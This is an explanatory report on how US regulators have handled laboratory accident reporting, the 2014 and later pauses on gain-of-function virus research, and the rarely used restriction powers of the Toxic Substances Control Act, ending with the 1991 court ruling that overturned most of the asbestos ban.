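Most of the 273 reports had little to do with research. Laboratories not registered with the program sent 190 of them and accounted for 876 of the 945 people. These are typically hospital or diagnostic laboratories, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contained a listed pathogen. The 230 registered institutions sent the other 83.

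The total has risen since 2018, when there were 193 reports of releases, according to a government report to Congress published by Judicial Watch. The increase could be due to more accidents, better reporting, or more testing of patients.

The program also says that no laboratory worker has died from regulated work since it began in 2003. This excludes a University of Chicago geneticist who died in 2009 after catching a weakened strain of plague bacteria, because the program had exempted that strain from its rules.

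### Five cases

The times below run from the first illness, lapse or inspection to the restriction.

| Case | First sign | Restriction | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | A sick employee | Virus stocks limited to two laboratories worldwide | About two years to the decision |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Sick researchers and a nurse | Institute closed, then new national rules | 29 days, then about seven more months |
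| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, 2019 | Infected students | Vaccine workshop closed | More than three months |
| Army laboratory, Fort Detrick, 2019 | An inspection | Laboratory closed | A few weeks |
| NIH laboratory, Fort Detrick, 2025 | Discovery by managers | Laboratory closed | 50 days |

Birmingham had an earlier outbreak in 1966, when a photographer at the university's medical school caught a mild form of smallpox. Laboratory records show that staff one floor below were handling that strain around the time he would have been infected. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of lab leaks*, his illness went undiagnosed for eight weeks, and at least 72 other people caught the disease. Nobody died. The accident was serious, but it led to no general rule, and the medical school was still working with smallpox 12 years later.

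In 1978 another photographer there, Janet Parker, caught the more dangerous form and died. Smallpox had disappeared from nature the year before. Timelines Wiki dates the World Health Organization's decision to restrict stocks to two laboratories to 1980, though the last of the other countries kept their virus until about 1984. Parker's death probably hastened a process that had already begun, since the organization had been urging laboratories to surrender their stocks and the Birmingham laboratory was due to close at the end of 1978. The restriction also did little harm to research, because with the disease gone few scientists still needed the live virus.

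The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, but a student in Singapore caught the virus in a laboratory that August, as did a researcher in Taiwan in December. Neither infected anyone else. A researcher in Beijing fell ill on March 25, 2004, and officials closed her institute on April 23, after a nurse who had treated her also caught SARS. Nine people in China became ill, and the researcher's mother died. China issued national rules for laboratories handling pathogens that November, and Singapore passed its own law in 2005. Both countries set conditions for dangerous work without banning research on SARS.

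The accident in Lanzhou, also in China, infected far more people, over 10,000 by Timelines Wiki's count. It happened at an animal vaccine factory, not at a research laboratory. In July and August 2019 the factory used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live *Brucella* bacteria over the neighborhood. Students at a nearby veterinary institute tested positive in late November, and the authorities closed the workshop on December 7. Nearly all the delay was therefore in detecting the outbreak. Brucellosis often begins like flu, and doctors had no reason to suspect a factory.

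### The two closures at Fort Detrick

In the summer of 2019, the CDC halted research at the Army's high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, after an inspection found that it did not meet safety standards (The Frederick News-Post, *Fort Detrick lab shut down after failed safety inspection*). One problem was the treatment of contaminated wastewater. No one is known to have fallen ill, and some work resumed in November. This is the clearest case in this section of a regulator acting before anyone was hurt. The CDC could do so because an inspector can judge a laboratory's procedures before they fail.

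The 2025 closure involved a neighboring NIH laboratory. According to The Blaze, a health official told Fox News that a contractor had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a personal dispute. If so, this was sabotage rather than an accident. The incident occurred on March 10, according to the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026). NIH's director said he learned of it only weeks later, and The DisInformation Chronicle, a commentator's newsletter, reported that a new acting head of the responsible NIH institute had uncovered the violations on his first day. NIH stopped all experiments on April 29. *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) quoted a source who said that safety incidents had been occurring there since the previous administration.

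So senior officials seem not to have known about the problem for most of the 50 days. Once they knew, they could act quickly because NIH owned the laboratory and could close it without going to court or holding a hearing.

The closure apparently lasted for months (Office of Senator Van Hollen). In March 2026, after it had ended, three members of Congress from Maryland were still asking what the FBI had found and whether safety rules had changed at any other laboratory of this kind. They also asked which studies the closure had harmed, and worried that NIH was moving away from research on biological threats. A closure can slow work on vaccines and treatments. If the agency is also changing its priorities, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it closed the laboratory for safety or for budget reasons.

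### From one laboratory to a whole field

A regulator can close a laboratory on evidence about that laboratory alone, but needs reason to think that others share its weakness before tightening the rules for everyone. The SARS infections in three places within eight months suggested that they did. Banning a line of research is harder to defend with accident reports, because opponents of the ban can always reply that better precautions would have prevented the accident. The smallpox decision came closest to such a ban, since it ended work with the live virus almost everywhere.

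Accidents at US government laboratories in 2014 preceded a pause in funding for certain virus experiments. The latest American restriction, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal money for experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread, if the consequences for society could be severe. Officials decide based on what an experiment might produce, whether or not an accident has happened. The policy doesn't create a system for reporting accidents, which might have helped show whether it restricts the right experiments.

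### The missing accident data

NIH once hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to estimate the risk of an accident in research that alters dangerous viruses. The firm could say which experiments were riskier than others but not how risky any of them was. Two of its staff attributed this to the lack of any standardized or comprehensive US system for tracking incidents in high-security laboratories (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*). The country apparently didn't know how many such laboratories were operating.

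The firm judged human error the largest source of risk, but data on it were especially scarce. In one of its scenarios, a worker was about 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to the alarm for a failed exhaust fan than the fan was to fail. The firm found only one set of measured error rates from biological laboratories, in a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians. For the rest, it borrowed rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, where workers may make mistakes at very different rates from laboratory researchers.

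Even a complete register of accidents would miss many infections. A survey of about 5,000 US laboratories, published in 1951, found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths, but laboratories could link only 16% of the infections to a known accident, according to Timelines Wiki. Practice has improved greatly since the days when scientists drew up cultures by mouth, but workers can still breathe in a pathogen without noticing, and they can't report an exposure they don't know about.

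Ritterson and Casagrande proposed a national database and research into errors and equipment failures, together costing perhaps $5 million a year. Their firm could have won some of that work, but its failure to produce an absolute estimate is good evidence of the gap in the data. A federal advisory board had also recommended a database, but the White House left it out of its January 2017 guidance.

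In 2025 NIH began requiring the committees that oversee biosafety at research institutions to publish their minutes, which can include reviews of accidents (Daily Caller News Foundation). In August 2026 it proposed a broader policy to replace its genetic engineering rules and took comments until October 19 (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The accompanying draft form, NIH (2026), requires a timeline, a root cause and corrective actions for each reportable incident. If laboratories complete it consistently, analysts could finally compare the causes of incidents.

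The proposal would still leave many near misses unrecorded, because it covers only incidents that pose a significant risk to human health. Reports would appear on each institution's own website instead of in one database. *Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* recommends a single agency to unify federal oversight, but concedes that creating one would be politically difficult. Such an agency could make consistent records easier to keep.

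### When reporting is punished

Suppose one laboratory has ten accidents a year and reports them all, while another has twenty and reports four. If the regulator investigates every laboratory that reports more than five, it will investigate the safer and more honest one. That laboratory can avoid the next investigation by reporting fewer accidents, and the regulator may then mistake the drop in reports for an improvement in safety.

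Institutions told Ritterson and Casagrande that they had similar worries about how outsiders would use their reports, and about getting a reputation for being unsafe because they reported too much. Nobody appears to have measured how many reports this fear prevents. The near absence of penalties for releases in 2024 may be one reason why laboratories sent in 273 reports, though it may also look like weak enforcement.

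The penalties for other lapses have become more frightening. In June 2026 federal prosecutors charged two NIH scientists with conspiring to smuggle mpox samples into the country and lying to border agents, although tests had shown that the virus was inactivated. A former CDC official quoted in KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* remembered reprimands for missing documents of this kind, but no arrests. Neither scientist has been convicted, and the alleged lies make their case different from an honest accident report. But a researcher who has just spilled a culture may overlook that difference and be afraid to report the spill.

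Aviation deals with this problem by keeping the reporting of mistakes separate from enforcement. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people, weeks after another airline's crew had made the same error and narrowly avoided a crash. That airline had warned its own pilots but not the rest of the industry. Crews can now report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly, but not for crimes or accidents. Accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their level in the early 1970s, though better aircraft and training also contributed.

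Laboratories would find it harder to stay anonymous. Only eight institutions registered with the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024 had laboratories at the highest safety level, so a description of an accident might identify the institution. People living nearby also have a reasonable claim to know about an escape. Participants at an NIH meeting said anonymous reports would encourage openness (NIH, 2026), but NIH's draft form would publish the name of the scientist in charge and identify other staff only by position. One compromise would be to publish reports of infections and escapes but keep reports of near misses confidential.

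Regulators can also punish concealment more heavily than the event itself. Under the July 2026 policy, a scientist whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition of banned research must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failing to recognize and report it can cost up to five years of federal funding. Suppose a laboratory would lose one year's funding by stopping and five years' funding if caught concealing the result. A laboratory that cares only about money will report only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above one in five. Heavier penalties lower that threshold, but they also give a laboratory that has already missed the deadline a stronger reason to stay silent.

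## What did the 2014 pause in gain-of-function funding do?

During the pause, the US government withheld new federal money from a small group of virus experiments while it worked out how to judge them. The pause affected 21 projects, ten of which officials later exempted, and it lasted 38 months instead of the planned year. The review that replaced it examined three projects in its first five years.

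Gain-of-function research alters an organism to give it a new ability or improve an existing one. Most of it is harmless, such as altering a bacterium to produce a medicine. The dispute is over the small part that could make a virus or other pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Scientists do this work to learn which changes in a natural virus should worry health officials, and to prepare vaccines and drugs. But an altered virus could escape, or someone could misuse the published results.

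### The bird flu dispute

In 2011 two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity urged the researchers and journals to leave out details that others could copy. The board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and journals published both in 2012.

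In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to a 60-day halt on experiments to make H5N1 flu more transmissible, so that governments and scientists could discuss them. The halt lasted a year. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that soon after it ended, the US government released two documents on research with H5N1 and other pathogens. One set up an extra review within the health department for proposals to make H5N1 more transmissible. So in 2013 the government chose to judge these experiments one at a time rather than stop them all.

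### The accidents of 2014

Three accidents at federal laboratories became public in the summer of 2014. In June, workers at a CDC laboratory sent out anthrax bacteria that they wrongly believed they had killed, which may have exposed as many as 75 staff, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. A few weeks later, FDA employees found 16 forgotten vials in storage, six of which contained smallpox virus. Then CDC disclosed that one of its flu laboratories had contaminated a sample of a mild bird flu with H5N1 and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory, where the sample killed chickens. Some CDC staff knew about the contamination more than six weeks before the agency's leaders did. Nobody appears to have fallen ill in any of the three cases.

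The CDC closed the two laboratories responsible and stopped shipments from its high-security laboratories. On October 17, the White House and the health department went further by announcing the funding pause.

None of the accidents arose from the research that the government then paused. The anthrax and smallpox samples were unrelated to research on making viruses more dangerous, and the flu accident was a mix-up of existing strains. The pause covered research on influenza, SARS and MERS (a respiratory disease first identified in 2012), but neither SARS nor MERS was involved in any of the accidents.

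### Cause or opportunity?

In its answers to common questions about the pause, the U.S. Government (2014) attributed the decision to that year's accidents, which had led officials to reconsider the risks and benefits. This explanation is more reasonable than the mismatch suggests. The chance that an experiment starts a pandemic is roughly

chance that the virus escapes × chance that it then spreads widely.

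An anthrax accident suggests the first factor is higher than officials had assumed, even in well-funded laboratories with strict rules. The scientists behind the 2011 studies had defended their work by saying they took every necessary precaution. Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, noted that after the accidents CDC's own director raised the possibility that people who handled pathogens regularly had become careless. An anthrax accident provides no information about the second factor, since anthrax hardly ever spreads between people.

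But the accidents don't explain why officials chose these experiments. The obvious remedy for careless handling was stricter safety practice, which CDC was already trying to enforce. Gain-of-function research was an available target because scientists had been arguing about it for three years. In July 2014 a group of them cited the accidents in a public statement calling for a halt to experiments that could create new pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks and benefits. Three months later the government adopted a very similar policy.

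On September 24, after all three accidents, the government had also issued final rules for research on 15 dangerous pathogens, which The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* described. They required scientists to alert their institutions to potentially dangerous work but did not stop it. SARS and MERS weren't on the list, according to Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014). The government had published a draft in early 2013, so the final rules may be weak evidence of what officials thought by September, but they do suggest that the accidents had not made a pause inevitable.

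The government probably acted when it did because of the accidents, without which officials might well have continued with the reviews they had chosen in 2013. The older dispute was probably why they restricted this line of research instead of only tightening laboratory procedures.

### What the government withheld

The U.S. Government (2014) announced that it would not release new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. The pause did not apply to testing natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to enhance them. Flu surveillance could generally continue, as could computer modeling and work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus.

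The pause applied more strongly to some projects than others, depending on who funded them and how. Agencies ordered their contractors to stop, but only asked researchers to stop if they were partway through a federal grant or funded by anyone else. The government could act immediately because deciding how to spend its own money required no new law, no hearing and no proof that anyone had been harmed. But because the pause worked through funding, it gave the government no power over laboratories that didn't need federal money.

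The pause also shifted the burden of proof. Ordinarily, a project that had passed scientific review could get funding unless someone found a reason to refuse it. Under the pause, a covered project could get funding only if the head of the funding agency found in writing that the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected. Shea reported that the letters went to at least 14 institutions, and that the NIH institute responsible for most of this work had awarded 1,008 grants in fiscal year 2013. By the end of the pause, NIH put the number of affected projects at 21 and had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. MERS was then killing people in the Middle East, and some of the MERS researchers were trying to develop a mouse that could catch the disease so that they could test treatments on it. The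 exemptions limited the damage, but exempting nearly half of the projects also suggests that the original definition was too broad.

### Three years instead of one

The plan allowed six months for the advisory board's recommendations and three more for a new policy. The recommendations alone took 19 months.

NIH commissioned a risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific, the firm that lacked the accident data to estimate absolute risks. Estimates by other scientists show how much the missing figures mattered. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby, who supported a moratorium, estimated in late 2014 that a high-security laboratory had about a 0.2% chance per year of infecting a worker. If the worker had caught a dangerous and transmissible flu virus, they put the chance of it spreading widely at 5% to 60%. The chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year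 would then be between

0.2% × 5% = 0.01% and 0.2% × 60% = 0.12%.

At those rates, ten laboratories doing this work for ten years would have a 1% to 11% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch study, replied with an estimate many orders of magnitude lower, arguing that his laboratory took far more precautions than the ones in the data. Because the estimates differed so much, officials could not simply set a maximum acceptable risk and reject the experiments that exceeded it.

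The board had only Gryphon's relative comparisons to work from. In May 2016 it concluded that most gain-of-function research needed no additional oversight, except for a small group of experiments likely to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. It recommended a special review of these experiments before funding and said that some studies should not go ahead at all, but it did not propose banning the whole category.

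The White House issued guidance based on this advice in January 2017. The health department adopted its own version 11 months later, and NIH lifted the pause only after that, as The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that December. From then on, a panel from across the department considered whether a proposal's benefits justified its risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question.

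### A review with almost nothing to review

By early 2023 the department's panel had examined three projects, including work by both groups behind the 2011 dispute. The department approved that work without announcing it, and the public found out from a report in *Science* in 2019.

The low number could mean that very few experiments were dangerous enough to qualify, as the advisory board had expected. But the panel saw only what NIH sent it, and NIH was deciding whether to delay research it already considered worth funding. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the department had not explained what "reasonably anticipated" meant, a phrase the 2014 pause had also used.

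An NIH committee had to interpret those words in mid-2016, when it considered a proposal for bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports that members discussed their concerns but relied on assumptions and let the work proceed without deeper checks. The organization campaigns against such research, so its account is not neutral, but it is based on government emails.

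NIH did attach a condition to the grant. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers had to stop and notify the agency. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth Alliance, which held the grant, had failed to report a relevant result promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. (NIH also said the viruses in these experiments were too different from the COVID-19 virus to have given rise to it.) The threshold was clear, but NIH depended on the researchers to report crossing it.

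### New rules, replaced before they began

The COVID-19 pandemic and the controversy over Wuhan led the White House to tighten the rules again in May 2024. According to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), more studies would need special review, though fewer than under the previous year's proposal. The rules divided risky research into two categories and required department-level review for the more dangerous one. Supporters quoted by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health argued that the existing restrictions could not ensure safety and that the new ones would establish strong oversight.

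The rules were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House 120 days to revise or replace the rules.

In June 2025, NIH ended support for such work in "countries of concern" or where foreign oversight was inadequate, and suspended the rest (NIH, 2025). Researchers had until June 30 to report any of their projects that met the new definition but NIH had missed, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*.

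This time the restriction reached well beyond pandemic viruses. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis and HIV, reported that NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. A letter from NIH's deputy director listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually consider it likely to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH also stopped some antibody studies that involved no direct work with a pathogen, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*.

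### The 2026 ban

The White House approved the replacement policy on July 20, 2026, more than 14 months after the order. The policy bars federal funding for any experiment that meets two conditions. First, the experiment is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Second, it "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

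The seven outcomes are so broad that much depends on the second condition. For example, a study of how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug could easily involve one of them. Whether the government may fund the study then depends on how much harm officials think the result could do. The policy gives examples of serious consequences, including a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals, but sets no numerical threshold for how likely they must be.

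Borderline projects go to a new review body, which should normally advise the funding agency within 90 days on whether they fall under the ban. Researchers and their institutions make the first judgment for every project, and the body may audit up to 25% of the cases in which they say there is no problem. These audits address a weakness of the 2017 system, in which reviewers saw only what the funding agency referred to them. The body is only partly independent, because the funding agencies set it up, its members include officials, and the agency can in principle reject its recommendation.

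The ban generally exempts research done purely on computers, even if it designs new biological agents, as long as no country or organization on a list of concern is involved. The ban can apply once someone proposes to make such an agent.

NIH's 2025 suspension of projects was supposed to last only until the new rules were issued. But NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) extended it until agencies had issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. In early September, NIH still listed the projects as paused in its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The deadline for the guidance is unclear because one passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days, until November 17, and another gives them 180, until January 16, 2027.

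All three temporary halts have lasted much longer than planned.

| Halt | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' moratorium, 2012 | 60 days | About 12 months |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Less than a year | 38 months |
| Funding suspension, 2025 | Until a new policy, due in 120 days | At least 16 months |

None of the pauses had an end date that would have forced a decision. In both government halts, funding would resume only after officials had finished a new policy, so they could prolong the restriction by finishing late. Researchers bore most of the burden of the delay. An automatic expiry date would have put more pressure on officials, but it could also have allowed the experiments to restart before anyone had decided how to judge them.

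### The case for stopping the research

Supporters of tight restrictions argue that a pandemic could kill millions of people who had no say in the experiment and nothing to gain from it. Even a small chance of a pandemic may then be too high, especially if a safer experiment could provide much of the same information. Researchers can sometimes study isolated genes or weakened viruses instead. The 2014 pause was supposed to allow time to compare the risky experiments with such alternatives.

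A pause also limits the risk while people argue about how large it is. The 2014 pause led to a public risk assessment and a clearer definition of the experiments that needed extra attention. Three years of dispute had produced neither. The pause also held up 11 projects that never received an exemption. If Lipsitch and Inglesby were even roughly right, that was a small loss compared with the risk it avoided, but by Fouchier's estimate the pause barely improved safety.

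The government's case for its 2026 policy rests partly on distrust of earlier reviews. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition on this kind of research. He has argued elsewhere that funding agencies should no longer evaluate their own work. Senator Rand Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create a separate agency that would review risky projects for every federal department. An agency created by law would be harder for the next president to abolish than a review body created by policy.

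### Vaccines and surveillance

Health officials can sequence the genes of a new flu virus quickly, but they need to know which mutations make it more dangerous. Gain-of-function experiments can help them decide which strains to watch and which vaccines to prepare. Critics say that a mutation that matters in one laboratory strain may have a different effect in another, so the results may be less useful for prediction than they seem.

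The 2014 exemptions for surveillance and urgent work reduced the risk of losing useful research. The 2026 policy also permits developing essential medical products and offers faster review during a declared emergency. But research that proves useful in an outbreak may have begun years before anyone could call it urgent. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and better training instead.

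A separate restriction affects surveillance more directly. In October 2026 NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers objected that this contradicted the network's purpose. Collecting an unknown virus carries some risk of infection, but people may catch the virus anyway if it goes undetected.

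### Vague definitions

Scientists often cannot predict whether altering a virus will make it more dangerous, and the experiment may be meant to find out. A rule limited to experiments expected to make a virus more dangerous will miss surprises, but extending it to every experiment that could do so may cover a large part of microbiology. In 2014, critics worried that the pause might interfere with modifying seasonal flu for vaccine research.

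Even people who want stricter controls have found the latest wording hard to interpret. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Lipsitch, who cautiously supported the 2025 order, said agencies could make the new policy anything from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research in general. With up to five years of federal funding at stake, a cautious university may reject a harmless project because it might fall under the ban, and nobody will count that project among the ones the government stopped.

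### Laboratories that don't need the money

Since 2014, the United States has restricted this research mainly through federal funding, which gives the government little control over work that someone else pays for. In 2022, Boston University researchers altered a coronavirus, and NIH learned of the experiments from news reports. The university said it had paid for the work itself and did not need NIH's approval.

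The 2024 rules tried to close part of this gap by asking any institution that received federal money for life-science research to oversee its privately funded work in a similar way. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quoted a researcher who expected this to have a wide effect because NIH funds so much research around the world. The 2026 policy keeps this approach. Universities with federal funding must report risky projects paid for by others, but a company that receives no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research in the United States would require new legislation. The government's new rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA have the same gap, and Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend them beyond federally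 funded science.

Withdrawing funding can even reduce American influence over research abroad. Shea warned in 2014 that a moratorium might move the research to countries with fewer restrictions, though nobody seems to have measured whether it did. NIH's power to require the Wuhan researchers to stop and report when a virus crossed a threshold came only from helping to fund their work. If another government funds the next experiment, NIH can't impose such a condition and may not learn that the experiment happened.

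## Why did US chemical law so rarely end in a restriction?

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a chemical already in use stayed on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could show that it posed an unreasonable risk and that no milder remedy would be enough. In the Act's first 40 years, EPA used its main power to restrict only five such chemicals or groups of chemicals, and a court overturned most of the largest restriction, a ban on asbestos. In 2016, Congress made restrictions easier for EPA to justify. EPA has issued them faster since then, but they still take years and courts still overturn some of them.

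### Old chemicals and new ones

When the Act took effect, American companies were already making or importing tens of thousands of industrial chemicals, and they could continue without showing that the chemicals were safe. A company that wanted to introduce a new chemical had to notify EPA at least 90 days in advance and hand over any safety data it had, but it didn't have to run tests. If EPA took no action during the review, which it could extend by up to 90 days, production could start. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2005 that only about 15% of these notices included health or safety tests. EPA scientists often had to estimate a chemical's dangers by comparing it with similar, better-known chemicals.

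To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk", which meant weighing the harm against the chemical's usefulness and the cost of restricting it. EPA then had to choose the "least burdensome" remedy that would protect people adequately. If a company sued, EPA needed "substantial evidence" for its decision, a stricter test than courts normally apply to regulations.

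EPA acted far more often on new chemicals than on existing ones. By GAO's count, EPA's reviews had reduced the risks of more than 3,500 of about 32,000 new chemicals by 2005, for example by limiting how companies could use them. Part of the reason is that nobody has yet built a factory or found customers for a new chemical, so restricting it costs little. A company waiting to start production also has a reason to accept conditions quickly, while the maker of an existing chemical keeps profiting from it for as long as the dispute lasts.

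### Evidence before evidence

To require companies to test a chemical, EPA normally had to issue a formal rule finding that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" and that existing data were inadequate. If nobody had tested the chemical, EPA had little evidence for the finding of risk that it needed to require testing.

In 1988 a federal appeals court decided that EPA needed only a more than theoretical basis for suspecting a risk to order tests on a chemical. EPA could also order tests without suspecting harm if companies made a chemical in substantial quantities and enough of it reached people or the environment, but it then needed data on exposure. In 1990 another appeals court told EPA to explain what it meant by "substantial" in a testing rule for the solvent cumene. According to GAO, a testing rule could take two to ten years, and by 2005 EPA had required tests for fewer than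 200 existing chemicals.

Companies had little reason to test their chemicals themselves. The Act required them to tell EPA if they learned that a product posed a substantial risk, so a company that ran no tests had nothing to report. The European Union later dealt with this by requiring companies to supply data before selling a chemical.

### The asbestos ban

A lack of evidence doesn't explain what happened with asbestos, a heat-resistant, fibrous mineral once common in insulation, cement and brakes. In 1898, British factory inspectors reported that its dust was injuring workers. A British government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers it examined. The epidemiologist Richard Doll linked the dust to lung cancer in 1955. By the mid-1960s, other researchers had connected it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen, even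 in people who had only lived near a mine or with an asbestos worker.

US workplace regulators set their first asbestos limit in 1971, at 12 fibers per cubic centimeter of air, and had cut it to 0.2 by 1991. EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering action on asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Its experts reviewed more than 100 studies. The agency proposed several options in 1986, and in July 1989 it issued a rule banning most asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. EPA expected the ban to save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

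Companies sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. On October 18, 1991, the court threw out most of the rule.

### The court's reasoning

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit accepted that asbestos was dangerous. It objected mainly that EPA had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation. The five versions of the ban that EPA studied differed only in their dates. The Act listed milder remedies, such as warning labels and limits on quantities, and the judges said EPA should have started with the least burdensome and worked upward, estimating the costs and benefits of each. It could impose a ban only if it showed that nothing milder would reduce the risk enough. EPA had skipped these estimates because it believed that no exposure to asbestos was completely safe, but the judges answered that Congress had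 not asked for zero risk.

This required a great deal of analysis. With ten products and six alternatives to a ban, for example, EPA might need 60 estimates of costs and benefits, and a company could challenge each one.

The judges also criticized how EPA had discounted the benefits. Economists usually give less weight to costs and benefits that lie further in the future. EPA used a rate of 3% a year but counted each benefit from the time a worker would have inhaled the fibers, although the resulting disease often takes decades to appear. The judges wanted it to count from the time of the injury. If a death comes 30 years after exposure, the change multiplies the benefit of preventing it by

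1 ÷ 1.03³⁰ ≈ 0.41.

Applied to the whole rule, this would reduce the 148 discounted lives to about 61 and raise the average cost per life from roughly $3–5 million to $7–13 million. (Not every death would come exactly 30 years later, so these figures are only a guide.)

EPA had also counted only the lives it expected to save by 2000. It argued that the uncounted lives saved after that justified the high cost of some of the bans. The judges said that a 13-year period was unreasonably short and that EPA could not use uncounted lives to justify costs no matter how high. This criticism could have helped EPA in a second attempt, because a longer period would have added to the benefits. For example, a 20-year-old starting work in 1991 could expect to be exposed for decades after 2000.

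The average also concealed large differences between products. These were EPA's own estimates for some of them.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
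| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The judges declined to say how much was too much to spend, but they concluded that the EPA had not seriously considered the cost, because it was willing to defend its figures for asbestos shingles.

The judges were equally troubled that EPA had refused to assess the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos. EPA argued that asbestos was a known and serious hazard and that action should not wait. The judges replied that "a death is a death", and that once someone presented credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, EPA had to compare the risks. Brakes were the most important example. Most new cars already had safe brakes without asbestos, but an engineering study that EPA commissioned had found that substitutes might not work as well in older cars designed for asbestos brakes. If so, the ban could cause fatal crashes.

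For water pipes, the most likely substitute was PVC, a plastic made from a chemical that causes cancer. EPA had estimated elsewhere that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year, while the pipe ban would save about three lives in 13 years. This comparison was somewhat unfair to EPA, since the estimate of 20 deaths covered the whole PVC industry rather than the extra pipe that the ban would require. But EPA had not estimated how many deaths the extra pipe might cause.

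Finally, EPA added a new method of estimating exposure after its public hearings ended, so companies could not question it. That method accounted for almost 80% of the expected benefits of banning gaskets.

### What survived

The Fifth Circuit let EPA ban any future uses of asbestos and products that American companies had stopped making or importing before the rule. EPA later determined that the discontinued products were flooring felt and four kinds of paper product. The court also upheld EPA's decisions to treat all types of asbestos as similarly dangerous and to use the Act for a hazard that affected many industries.

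EPA asked whether the ban still covered products that had left the market because of it. The judges said it covered only products that had already left the market by July 12, 1989, the day EPA issued the rule. A company that had obeyed the first stage of the ban could therefore resume making its product.

### Was the court to blame?

Much of the ruling follows from the wording of the Act. Congress wrote "least burdensome" into it, and the provision's Senate sponsor had said that EPA should not impose one control if a less burdensome one would be effective. The estimates also showed that the bans on pipe and shingles were poor value, because the same money could probably have saved many more lives elsewhere. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, used these bans in his 1993 book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* as an example of regulators spending heavily to remove the last traces of a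 risk. By then, lawsuits, workplace limits and public fear had reduced American asbestos use by more than 90% from its 1973 peak.

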